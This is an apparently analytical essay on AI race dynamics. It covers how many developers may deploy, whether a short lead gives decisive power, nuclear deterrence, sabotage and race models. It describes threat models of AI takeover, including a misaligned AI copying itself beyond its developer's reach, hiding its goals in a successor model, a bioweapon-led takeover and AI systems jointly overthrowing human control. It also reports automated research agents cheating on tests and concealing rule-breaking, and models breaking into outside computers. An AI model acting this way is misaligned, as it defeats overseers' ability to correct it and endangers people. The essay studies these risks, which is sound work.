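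If each of six deployments has an independent 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, the risk that at least one is misaligned is 47 per cent. If the risks are correlated as in the earlier beta distribution, it is 22 per cent. A first mover would have had to stop everyone else from deploying within about three months to keep the risk at 10 per cent.

Open release makes the later part of this count less meaningful. From April 2026, anyone could download Kimi K2.6, so the number of possible deployers no longer depended on how many companies could train such a model. Users who ran it unchanged would add few independent draws, but some would retrain it, and each new version might fail in its own way. A lack of computing power would not limit them for long, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

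How quickly followers catch up in a fast takeoff depends on whether they can still learn from the leader. In the earlier model of a tenfold speed-up, a one-year lag shrinks to seven weeks for a developer that makes 30 per cent of its discoveries itself. At that rate, all six developers in the table would reach the threshold within about five weeks of one another, and the first mover would have about two weeks to stop the second. If each developer relied entirely on its own research, the lags would stay as they are in the table, and a three-month takeoff would end before the second developer reached the threshold.

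## How large a lead would let one developer overrule the rest

A developer with the best AI gains power over others only if it uses that AI to disable its rivals, win over a government, build better weapons or become richer than everyone else. Its rivals can defend themselves in the meantime, and some of them may have nuclear weapons.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) says a country has a decisive strategic advantage only if it can get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely, and finds it far from clear that AI will make this possible. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in that time.

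Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain where such views differ by imagining that AI advances through numbered levels of capability. People who expect the winner to take everything seem to imagine a level that dominates every level below it, including the one just before. But level 30 might dominate level 15 and have only a modest advantage over level 29. In that case, a developer would have to get far ahead of its rivals to dominate them, and reaching a particular level first would not be enough.

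### Routes from better AI to control

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines an agent's control as the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access. By this definition, an official of ordinary ability who runs a power grid has much more control than a brilliant system with no connection to the outside world, which has almost none. To overrule others, a developer therefore has to use its system's intelligence to gain control.

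Breaking into computers is probably the quickest way for one developer to overrule the rest, since an AI can test attacks at the speed of software and doesn't need a factory. Luuk accepts that an attack could escalate very fast where everything is digital, such as in automatic financial transfers or cloud services that anyone with the right credentials can reconfigure. Escalation would take longer where an action requires a physical key or the approval of several people.

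An AI could also persuade people to give it access. Luuk argues that persuading one person achieves little in an organisation that divides authority and confirms requests through a separate channel. He concedes that companies have commercial reasons to give AI wide permissions and to remove approval steps that slow it down.

Persuasion on a larger scale might win over a whole government. Kokotajlo had accepted Paul Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff for the sake of argument. Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull far enough ahead in technology to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up, but he did not think a company could do it. Kokotajlo quotes him in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* and replies that small groups often gain control of large ones, as in his scenario of a company that captures the US government.

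For a takeover of this kind, the company's lead over officials, courts and voters matters more than its lead over other AI developers. A rival with AI almost as good could still expose the attempt or try to capture the same government itself.

Economic growth is the least aggressive route to a decisive advantage. A country that outgrew the rest of the world would gain that advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms, according to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* The analysis concludes that the leading country could outgrow the others only if it tried hard, and it does not address whether they would use force to prevent this. Outgrowing them could also take years.

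A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that an AI controlling more than half of world output could probably conquer the rest by ordinary military force. That share would be an upper limit on the lead needed, since an AI with better weapons or unusual powers of persuasion should need less. The commenter hoped to find a lower limit in human history, since nobody has talked their way into ruling the world, though some have come fairly close. The range between these limits is enormous, and nuclear weapons make even the upper one doubtful.

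### Control without a fast takeoff

Kaj Sotala argued in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) that an AI might gain control without becoming vastly more intelligent than people. It would need only one offensive ability good enough to overcome the corresponding defence. In his example, an AI is excellent at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate human society, then uses legally purchased drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities.

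His argument relies on attack being easier than defence. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that attackers adapt faster than institutions such as police forces and that defenders have to succeed every time. A plague that is easy to produce can cost millions of dollars to contain. But Schneier says that society has mostly won so far, because attackers have been unable to do enough damage to destroy the underlying social system.

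The attacker also has to survive its own attack. An AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power stations would lose its power supply if it killed the operators, so Sotala thinks it would need to be able to rebuild as well as destroy. A commenter on the essay noted that this requirement will become easier to meet as people automate more infrastructure. Sotala adds that an AI in immediate danger of being shut down might attack even if it wasn't sure it could rebuild.

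If he is right, a small lead in one dangerous field could matter more than a large lead in general ability, and control could come even in a slow takeoff. But if a modest advantage over human defences is enough to devastate the world, several developers' systems may have that ability within months of one another. The United States and the Soviet Union each built an arsenal large enough to destroy the other, yet neither could overrule the other. An ability of this kind could cause a catastrophe without preventing later deployments.

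### The 30-year comparison

Kokotajlo argues from military history that a short lead could be decisive. He compares countries by Elo rating, the system that chess organisations use to rank players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was 400 points stronger than the entire world of about 1910, and claims that the strongest country has been that far ahead of the world of 30 years earlier several times in the last 300 years.

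In his warship example, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later ships soon made those steamships obsolete too. By "obsolete" he means roughly that one new ship could defeat a combined fleet of old ones. He also points to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly defeated large empires. He uses this history to support his claim that a lead of 3 years could be enough if AI makes progress 10 times as fast, or 0.3 years if it makes progress 100 times as fast.

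In his own account, any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted. He puts the Axis powers of 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which would give them roughly a 15 per cent chance of winning. A leading AI developer would likewise have to defeat the strongest coalition that could form in time, which could be far stronger than the developer in second place.

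The comparison also assumes that a country could take its strength with it to another era. The German army of 1939 needed fuel, steel and munitions from the economy of 1939, and Germany imported some of its supplies. The factories and refineries of 1910 could not have matched these in quantity or quality. German tanks might have conquered the nearest countries and then run out of fuel, although with enough time Germany might have rebuilt its industry using what it had captured. An AI developer has a similar weakness because it depends on other companies for chips and electricity, even if it has better algorithms.

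Technological superiority may not bring political control either. The United States had much better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan but lost both wars, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace pointed out when Luisa Rodriguez interviewed him and his colleague Nikita Lalwani in November 2025.

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a more direct test, and it did not give the United States control of the world. Winter-Levy explains that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. The case shows that a leader can let a large military advantage expire. It doesn't refute Kokotajlo's claim, because four years is much less than 30 and he was writing about the ability to take over the world, which a country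 may choose not to use.

We can use his assumption to convert short leads in AI into their industrial-era equivalents.

| Lead in calendar time | Equivalent if progress is 10 times as fast | Equivalent if progress is 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5 months | 4 years |
| 4 months | 3 years | 33 years |
| 7 months | 6 years | 58 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |

Developers have recently been about four to seven months apart. If progress became 10 times as fast and the gap stayed the same, the leader's advantage, measured in years of progress at the recent pace, would be roughly as long as the American nuclear monopoly. If progress became 100 times as fast, the advantage would exceed Kokotajlo's 30 years. But faster progress also tends to shorten the gap. If the gap shrank to two weeks, even a hundredfold speed-up would give the leader an advantage of only about four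 years.

### Nuclear deterrence

A country deters nuclear attack by keeping a second-strike capability, the ability to respond with devastating force after being hit. Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider this the main limit on what a lead in AI could achieve. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't force Russia to give up anything it considers vital, because Russia can threaten nuclear escalation. So owning most of the world's output might not be enough to rule the world.

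They describe three ways AI could help a country remove an opponent's second strike. It could find and destroy all of the opponent's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or strengthen missile defences enough to stop the missiles that survive.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another underwater. AI could combine data from thousands of sensors and pick out faint signals that people would miss. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

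The attacker would also have to find all the submarines at the same time. Suppose a rival has ten at sea, and AI gives the attacker an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all ten is about 60 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of finding them all, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance for each submarine. One submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

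Road-mobile missile launchers look more vulnerable. Countries already collect more satellite images than their analysts can examine, and AI could search them for vehicles whose appearance and speed are well known. The defender can respond with decoys, netting over roads and faster launchers, none of which require advanced AI. The launch networks may be more vulnerable still, since an attacker could reach them through software even if leaders were in bunkers 700 metres underground.

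No country could rehearse any of these attacks against its real target. A president would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's claim that it had located every enemy weapon. *Demonstrating Restraint* also argues that an attacker would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which would depend on several demanding technical conditions.

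Aschenbrenner disagrees. In another passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he predicts that the military advantage from superintelligence would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He may be right about a lead of many years, since AI that far ahead could invent methods nobody has thought of. But the difficulty of finding every submarine is strong evidence that a slight lead would not be decisive.

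A fast takeoff could make deterrence less reliable. Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress produces a military advantage faster than other countries can adapt. Countries would see a rival filling the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice if it got much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects. Even so, armed forces take time to test new technology and change their procedures, and Winter-Levy doubts that a sudden AI breakthrough would eliminate those delays.

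Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect everything a country has. A leader that only wanted to stop a rival's AI project would not have to conquer the country, and the rival might not risk nuclear war over its data centres. But it might take that risk if it believed AI would decide its survival.

### Factories and experiments

A developer that designs a better weapon still has to test it and build it in large numbers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe (2023), who doubt, based on earlier general-purpose technologies, that advances in AI would quickly bring military dominance. Military strength may depend mainly on having many important weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly.

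Luuk uses a simulation to study how much intelligence speeds up discovery. An agent works through 100 possible discoveries, some of which become available only after others, and in most scenarios these are mixed with useless ideas. The agent tests one idea at a time, and each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. Luuk defines intelligence as the chance that the agent picks the best idea available instead of a random one, and sets it at 90 per cent for a superintelligent agent and 10 per cent for a regular one. Each scenario is run 100 times.

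| Scenario | Average time, regular agent | Average time, superintelligent agent | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: most knowledge already available | 22 | 12 | 1.8 times |
| Hard: the same, with three useless ideas for every real one | 98 | 13 | 7.5 times |
| Digital: little knowledge, quick tests | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 times |
| Digital, with approval delays | 146 | 52 | 2.8 times |
| Physical: little knowledge, tests take 100 times as long | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times |
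| Physical, with approval delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times |

The superintelligent agent takes almost the same time on the easy task and the hard one. Its speed-up is larger on the hard task because the regular agent wastes more time on useless ideas. Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who expects a fast takeoff, because intelligence gives a large speed-up only when good ideas are hard to find, but in the physical world those ideas also take a long time to test.

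Approval delays slow the superintelligent agent more than the regular one. In the digital scenario, the delays make the superintelligent agent take about five times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long. The regular agent already spends most of its time on failed tests, so the delays increase its total time by a smaller proportion.

The speed-ups depend heavily on the simulation's assumptions. An agent's chance of picking a useful idea is β + (1 − β)r, where β is the chance that it picks deliberately and r is the share of available ideas that would work. Luuk set β at 90 per cent for the superintelligent agent and 10 per cent for the regular one, so the ratio between their chances can never exceed 9. The ratio is 1.7 when half the ideas work (95 per cent against 55 per cent) and 8.3 when only 1 per cent do. If the regular agent picks deliberately only 0.9 per cent of the time, the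 limit rises to 100, and the speed-up in the physical scenario is 55 times. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how much faster than humans a real superintelligence would be.

It is more useful for showing how physical delays affect a lead. If each physical test takes about four days, the regular agent needs a year and the superintelligent one about six weeks. If each test takes a month, the regular agent needs about seven years and the superintelligent one about ten months. A developer four months ahead of its rivals would finish in time in the first case but not in the second, although its AI would be equally intelligent in both.

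Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could shorten later tests and that his simulation doesn't allow for this. The simulation also leaves out competition between developers and knowledge gained by reasoning alone. Real laboratories can run many experiments in parallel, but this helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Reasoning can't always replace an experiment. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012.

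These delays matter most if an AI needs new physical technology to gain control, and much less if existing weapons or computer networks are enough. Luuk agrees that in purely digital fields an AI could learn and act very quickly unless someone had built approval steps it couldn't bypass.

### Sabotage before the lead matures

Rivals can act before the leader has turned its lead into power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival project that attempts to dominate through AI. According to the summary in AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a country that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control and endanger everyone if it loses control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to intervene in either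 case, perhaps with cyberattacks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe that a developer currently couldn't stop a well-resourced country from sabotaging its data centre or hitting it with a missile, and that either attack could halt work there almost immediately. The leading developer would therefore need to be able to protect itself before its rivals recognised the danger and acted.

It is uncertain how much warning rival countries would get. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that training the best models requires many thousands of advanced chips, which makes projects fairly easy to see and attack, but that this could change. The threat of sabotage also requires projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet open enough for rival countries to monitor and sabotage them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability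 Problem* (2025) argues that countries would find it harder to observe one another's progress than supporters of deterrence admit.

A software intelligence explosion would be harder for rivals to detect, because it could happen on chips the leader already had. From outside, a data centre running a hundred thousand AI researchers might look much like one serving customers. Rivals could miss the explosion or attack a project that posed no immediate threat. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They expect countries to threaten sabotage anyway and want to make those threats more stable.

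Sabotage could prevent one developer from becoming dominant without reducing the number of deployments. If an attack delays the leader by six months, several followers may catch up, and all of them could deploy at about the same time. Sabotage prevents those deployments only if countries keep attacking every project that gets close to the threshold.

Rivals could also prepare to survive the leader's advantage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. If other countries did this too, the leader would need a larger lead to overrule them.

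### What a misaligned AI would need

How capable an AI must be to take control depends partly on its goals. A company or government that wants to dominate the world usually also wants its own people to survive and its economy to keep working. A misaligned AI may care about neither. Sotala imagines an AI that mainly wants to calculate the digits of pi and is willing to destroy civilisation to remove a threat to its work. An AI that wanted people now alive to be happy would have to find a less destructive method, which might require more advanced abilities.

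Nuclear deterrence may also have less effect on an AI than on a government. A threat to destroy cities deters a government, but an AI with copies in many countries has no cities to lose, and the locations of some copies might be unknown. The AI would still need power stations and working computers, so it would have some reason to avoid a nuclear war until it could maintain them without people.

At first, a misaligned AI may only need to escape correction. It could do this while controlling very little if it copied itself to computers its developer couldn't reach, or hid its own goals in the next model it helped to train. It would need an advantage over its developer's security team, but not over the world's armies. Kokotajlo came to focus less on decisive strategic advantage and more on points of no return. He thought the most plausible disaster was many powerful AI systems joining together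 to overthrow human control, which could happen without any developer being ahead of the others.

An AI's escape from human correction would not stop other developers from deploying their own systems. Suppose a misaligned AI escapes and needs two years to become powerful enough to prevent further deployments. If a new developer reaches the dangerous threshold every four months, five more could deploy before then. Their systems might compete with the escaped AI or cooperate with it, and an aligned one might help people contain it.

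## How a winner-takes-all race changes the risk of the first deployment

Developers that expect the winner to take everything may skip safety work to finish first, which raises the risk even if nobody ever becomes dominant. Let q be the chance that the first deployment is misaligned when developers race. It is probably higher than p, the chance when a developer takes its time.

People have accepted such risks before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists remained worried until the first test in 1945. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was building one, though Germany had surrendered by the time of the test.

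### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* presents a simple model of this pressure. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. If μ is small, capability matters little, and a team can overtake almost any other by dropping its precautions.

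A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the safety levels at which no team would gain by changing its own.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30 per cent chance of a payoff of 1. Accepting defeat gives it a 60 per cent chance of a payoff of 0.5, worth 0.3 on average, so it has no reason to cut its safety that far. If e is 1, defeat is worth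 nothing to the second team, and the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

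Risk rises with the enmity between teams and with how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether it needs to take risks to win. Weak teams take more risks once they know their own capabilities, and a leader with a close rival does too once teams know everyone's.

More teams usually mean more risk, but they can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and the best of five teams is rarely weak. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

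Nobody knows what μ or e would be for AI, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it gives up enough speed, but if alignment is hard, even a developer with no rivals would face some risk. The model is more useful for showing what makes a race dangerous, and nearly all of that danger follows from the assumption that only the first AI matters.

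### When one raced deployment is safer than several calm ones

A race might still be worth its extra risk if the winner then stopped everyone else. By the repeated-risk formula, one raced deployment is safer than N calm ones only if

q < 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 10 per cent and N at 5, the limit is 41 per cent. Racing could make the first deployment four times as dangerous and the total risk would still be slightly lower than with five calm deployments. If p is 33 per cent, racing can multiply it by at most 2.6 before the total risk is higher than with five calm deployments, and if p is 95 per cent, there is almost no room for an increase.

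The limit on q is lower if developers tend to succeed or fail together. Under the beta distribution used earlier, five deployments carry a risk of 21 per cent, so q has to be below 21 per cent. If the developers' risks are fully correlated, the limit is p, so any increase in risk from racing makes things worse.

In the table of race outcomes, the risk with five teams and an enmity of 1 exceeds the 41 per cent limit whatever the teams know about one another. With an enmity of 0.5, the risk is slightly above the limit if the teams know their own capabilities and well below it if they don't. A small change in how rivals see one another could therefore determine whether the race is safer than the calm alternative.

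The rule also assumes that the winner becomes dominant and stops the others, which is doubtful. If it doesn't, the others may go on racing and deploy systems that are just as dangerous. Suppose q is 20 per cent, half the limit. The total risk is then 20 per cent if the winner becomes dominant, but 67 per cent if all five developers deploy at that level of risk. For the race to be safer on average than five calm deployments, the winner needs at least a 56 per cent chance of becoming dominant. The worst case is that developers race because they wrongly expect the winner to dominate, since there are then as many deployments as before and each is riskier.

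### Capable followers

In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, when all capabilities are public, the winner is safer the further ahead it is. Stafford and colleagues reach a different conclusion in a preliminary draft, where they model two states over time. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may move up a level after each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version of the technology it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

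In one numerical example, a follower that deploys its best version has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it first catches up with the leader, it can deploy something equally effective with a 1 per cent chance of disaster. But the leader could win while the follower waits, so the follower deploys early if enmity is high and its technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. In these conditions, the overall risk falls if the follower catches up.

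If the rivals are less hostile, or the follower is too weak to win by gambling, the follower waits, and a close race is more dangerous than one with a wide gap. The safest position for a leader may be either level with its rival or so far ahead that the rival gives up. A takeoff lasting several months might leave rivals between these two positions, close enough to deploy a dangerous system and frightened enough to do it. A takeoff lasting days would give them less time to react.

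The draft also finds that safety research can backfire. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent, and neither deploys it if the risk is above about 20 per cent. Research that reduced the risk from 22 per cent to 16 per cent could therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because both states would then deploy a version they had been avoiding. This is less likely when enmity is high, since hostile states may deploy that version even at the higher risk.

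### Whether racing serves the racers

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) criticise the case for racing. For the sake of argument, they accept Aschenbrenner's view that superintelligence would give the leading country a decisive military advantage, and examine what else it would imply.

If a system could defeat the armed forces of every great power, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else. Losing control would also be more likely, because capabilities would probably have to rise extremely fast for the leader to get so far ahead that no coalition could resist it. Methods for controlling one generation of AI might then fail on the next, and researchers would have hardly any time to develop new ones.

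This is a good argument against someone who expects a sudden jump but treats the danger as small. It doesn't show that holding back would prevent the jump, which might happen whenever somebody automates AI research. Someone who expects gradual progress can reject its premise, but has less reason to race.

Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad. It then builds the system because 10 is less than 20. A government that reasons this way does not use the break-even rule and accepts any chance of losing control, q, that is below its chance of being beaten.

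But they think the choice is usually a stag hunt like Carlsmith's, in which each side holds back if it trusts the other to. In their example, both countries get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. So even quite unreliable inspections could be good enough.

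Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume. Each side gets 3 if both hold back, but a side that races alone gets 4, so each side races whatever the other does. The disagreement is about whether a country would rather win a dangerous race or have no race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe must be for states to prefer a moratorium. In its model, two states each choose either to race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and develop the technology safely. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe causes a loss of C. Losing to a safe rival is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and 0.3 if the winner's advantage is only 70 per cent.

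Their formulas give the following minimum values of C, when they assume little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Level with its rival, winner's advantage of 70% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, winner takes everything | Always | 1.4 |
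| That leader's rival | 3.6 | 16 |

If two evenly matched states expect a winner-takes-all outcome, both race at values below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to do so, which is the situation Katzke and Futerman describe. If the states expect the winner to gain less, the point at which they can agree to pause falls by half, so doubting that the winner will dominate makes it easier to hold back.

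When one state has a clear lead, its caution may let the less careful state deploy first. If C is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has little to gain from racing, but its rival races because it sees a chance to overtake.

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory, which corresponds to a C of at most 0. This largely explains why its teams race and states in the newer model may not. A moratorium can serve governments' interests if they regard extinction as several times worse than defeat, but it usually doesn't if they regard extinction as no worse.

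Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park later that year, and the AI safety institutes that several countries have since set up. This is evidence of concern, but a government can found an institute and still be unwilling to give up the lead. Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter and campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

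Their 15 per cent is also an assumption, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. If it were right, a race would easily pass the break-even test, as long as the winner stopped everyone else. A moratorium would be safer still. But the model ends when the first state succeeds, and the authors acknowledge that the loser might later build its own system.

### Spending a lead on safety

A developer whose nearest rival is four months behind can stop for almost four months to work on alignment and still deploy first. This is how a larger lead makes the winner safer in *Racing to the precipice*.

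How much a lead makes the first deployment safer depends on how much useful safety research the leader can do in that time. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the later hazard by about 64 per cent. Suppose q is 20 per cent if the leader deploys immediately, but the leader can instead use its whole lead for research that cuts the hazard at that rate. The other columns show the effect if AI makes safety research three or ten times as fast.

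| Lead spent on safety | q at the original pace | q at 3 times the pace | q at 10 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 days | 19% | 18% | 15% |
| 5 weeks | 18% | 15% | 8% |
| 4 months | 15% | 8% | 1% |
| 7 months | 12% | 4% | under 1% |

At the original pace, the lags measured in recent years would reduce the risk by a quarter to two fifths, which is useful but not enough to make a dangerous system safe. The lower figures are probably too optimistic, because the last problems are likely to be harder than the first.

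Faster research helps the leader only if its lead does not shrink in proportion. If everything becomes ten times as fast and the lead shrinks from four months to 12 days, q is still 15 per cent. The leader gains a lot if it keeps most of its four-month lead, but to do that it must make most of its discoveries itself.

Supporters of racing argue that safety research needs powerful AI, both to study and to use as a researcher, so slowing down would delay safety work as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing also shortens the time each generation of AI remains in use. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with each generation before a more capable one replaces it. They also point out that tests for dangerous behaviour are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test detects it.

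A plan on Redwood Research's blog combines the two views. It advises a hypothetical safety-minded developer to scale up its AI aggressively at first and devote most of its safety resources to preparation, such as improving security and getting ready to use AI for safety research. Once AI has made software research perhaps three times as fast, the developer might consider a long coordinated pause. This saves the developer's lead for when each month of it is most valuable, but the developer must first speed up the race and then pause when it has the most to gain from continuing.

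There is some reason to doubt that developers would do so. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke its commitment to give 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on aligning superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024. This happened well before any developer was close to dominance, when keeping the commitment would have required a much smaller sacrifice than it might during a takeoff.

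A leader also has to guess how long its lead is. If it plans to spend four months on safety and learns after two that a rival is about to deploy, it must either deploy an unfinished system or let the rival go first. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) ranks possible plans by how much time and political support they have. He estimates a 7 per cent risk of AI takeover with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and 75 per cent with almost no dedicated effort. These are personal estimates, but the range suggests he thinks the conditions of the first deployment matter a great deal.

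### What automated alignment research could add

AI has started to do some of this safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave each team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten kinds of misbehaviour in a small language model. These included deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on a single chip.

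According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. Their best methods also worked on tests the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared the agents' work with ideas from 28 human safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On the seven problems for which people submitted ideas, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average.

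An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running for two days would cost less than one person working for eight hours, not counting the chips used for training. But the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the two as directly comparable, and these figures do not show that alignment research has become 37 times cheaper.

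In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, it found a method that closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. A developer with a 12-day lead could fit in more than four such runs. If the results carried over to more dangerous systems, even a short lead could be very valuable.

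The improvements may not carry over. The agents worked on problems that already had good tests, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A monitor also found attempts to cheat in 2.4 per cent of the agents' runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping to score higher by chance, and others imitated the test in their training data or hid that they had broken a rule.

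*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that the hardest parts of alignment research have no such tests. Somebody has to judge whether good behaviour in an experiment means that a much more capable system is safe, and how strong many similar pieces of evidence are when combined. People often get these judgements wrong. An AI trained to win their approval will tend to make the mistakes they are least likely to notice, and copies of that AI may all make the same ones. This could produce a convincing safety assessment for a misaligned system, even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to deceive anyone.

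Bowkis and colleagues add that success is easier to measure in capability research than in alignment research. Automation may therefore speed up capability research more. Danger would then grow faster than the leader's ability to deal with it, and the leader would benefit less from its lead than the table suggests.

Current testing already misses serious problems. After its models broke into outside organisations' computers, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, but says finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult. A developer in a race could use its lead for automated safety work, see all its scores improve and still deploy with a q much higher than it believes. It would also have less reason to use any remaining time, because its test results would make the work look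 finished.

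## What the first developer must do to stop later deployments

Deploying first and becoming dominant does not by itself stop other developers from deploying. If the first developer's system is misaligned and takes control, later deployments no longer matter, because the catastrophe has already happened. If the system is aligned, rivals will keep building and deploying their own unless the first developer acts to stop them.

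Let s be the chance that an aligned first developer stops all later dangerous deployments. If every misaligned deployment is fatal and later developers fail independently of one another, then

risk = q + (1 − q)(1 − s)[1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)]

The first term, q, is the risk from the first deployment in a race. The rest of the formula covers the case in which the first system is aligned, the leader doesn't stop the others, and at least one of the remaining N − 1 deployments is misaligned.

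Suppose q is 30 per cent and four more developers are preparing to deploy. They may take more care once the race is over, so that each has a 10 per cent chance of deploying a misaligned system, or they may keep racing, so that each has a 30 per cent chance.

| Chance that an aligned leader stops the others | Total risk if the others calm down | Total risk if the others keep racing |
|---|---|---|
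| 100% | 30% | 30% |
| 75% | 36% | 43% |
| 50% | 42% | 57% |
| 25% | 48% | 70% |
| 0% | 54% | 83% |

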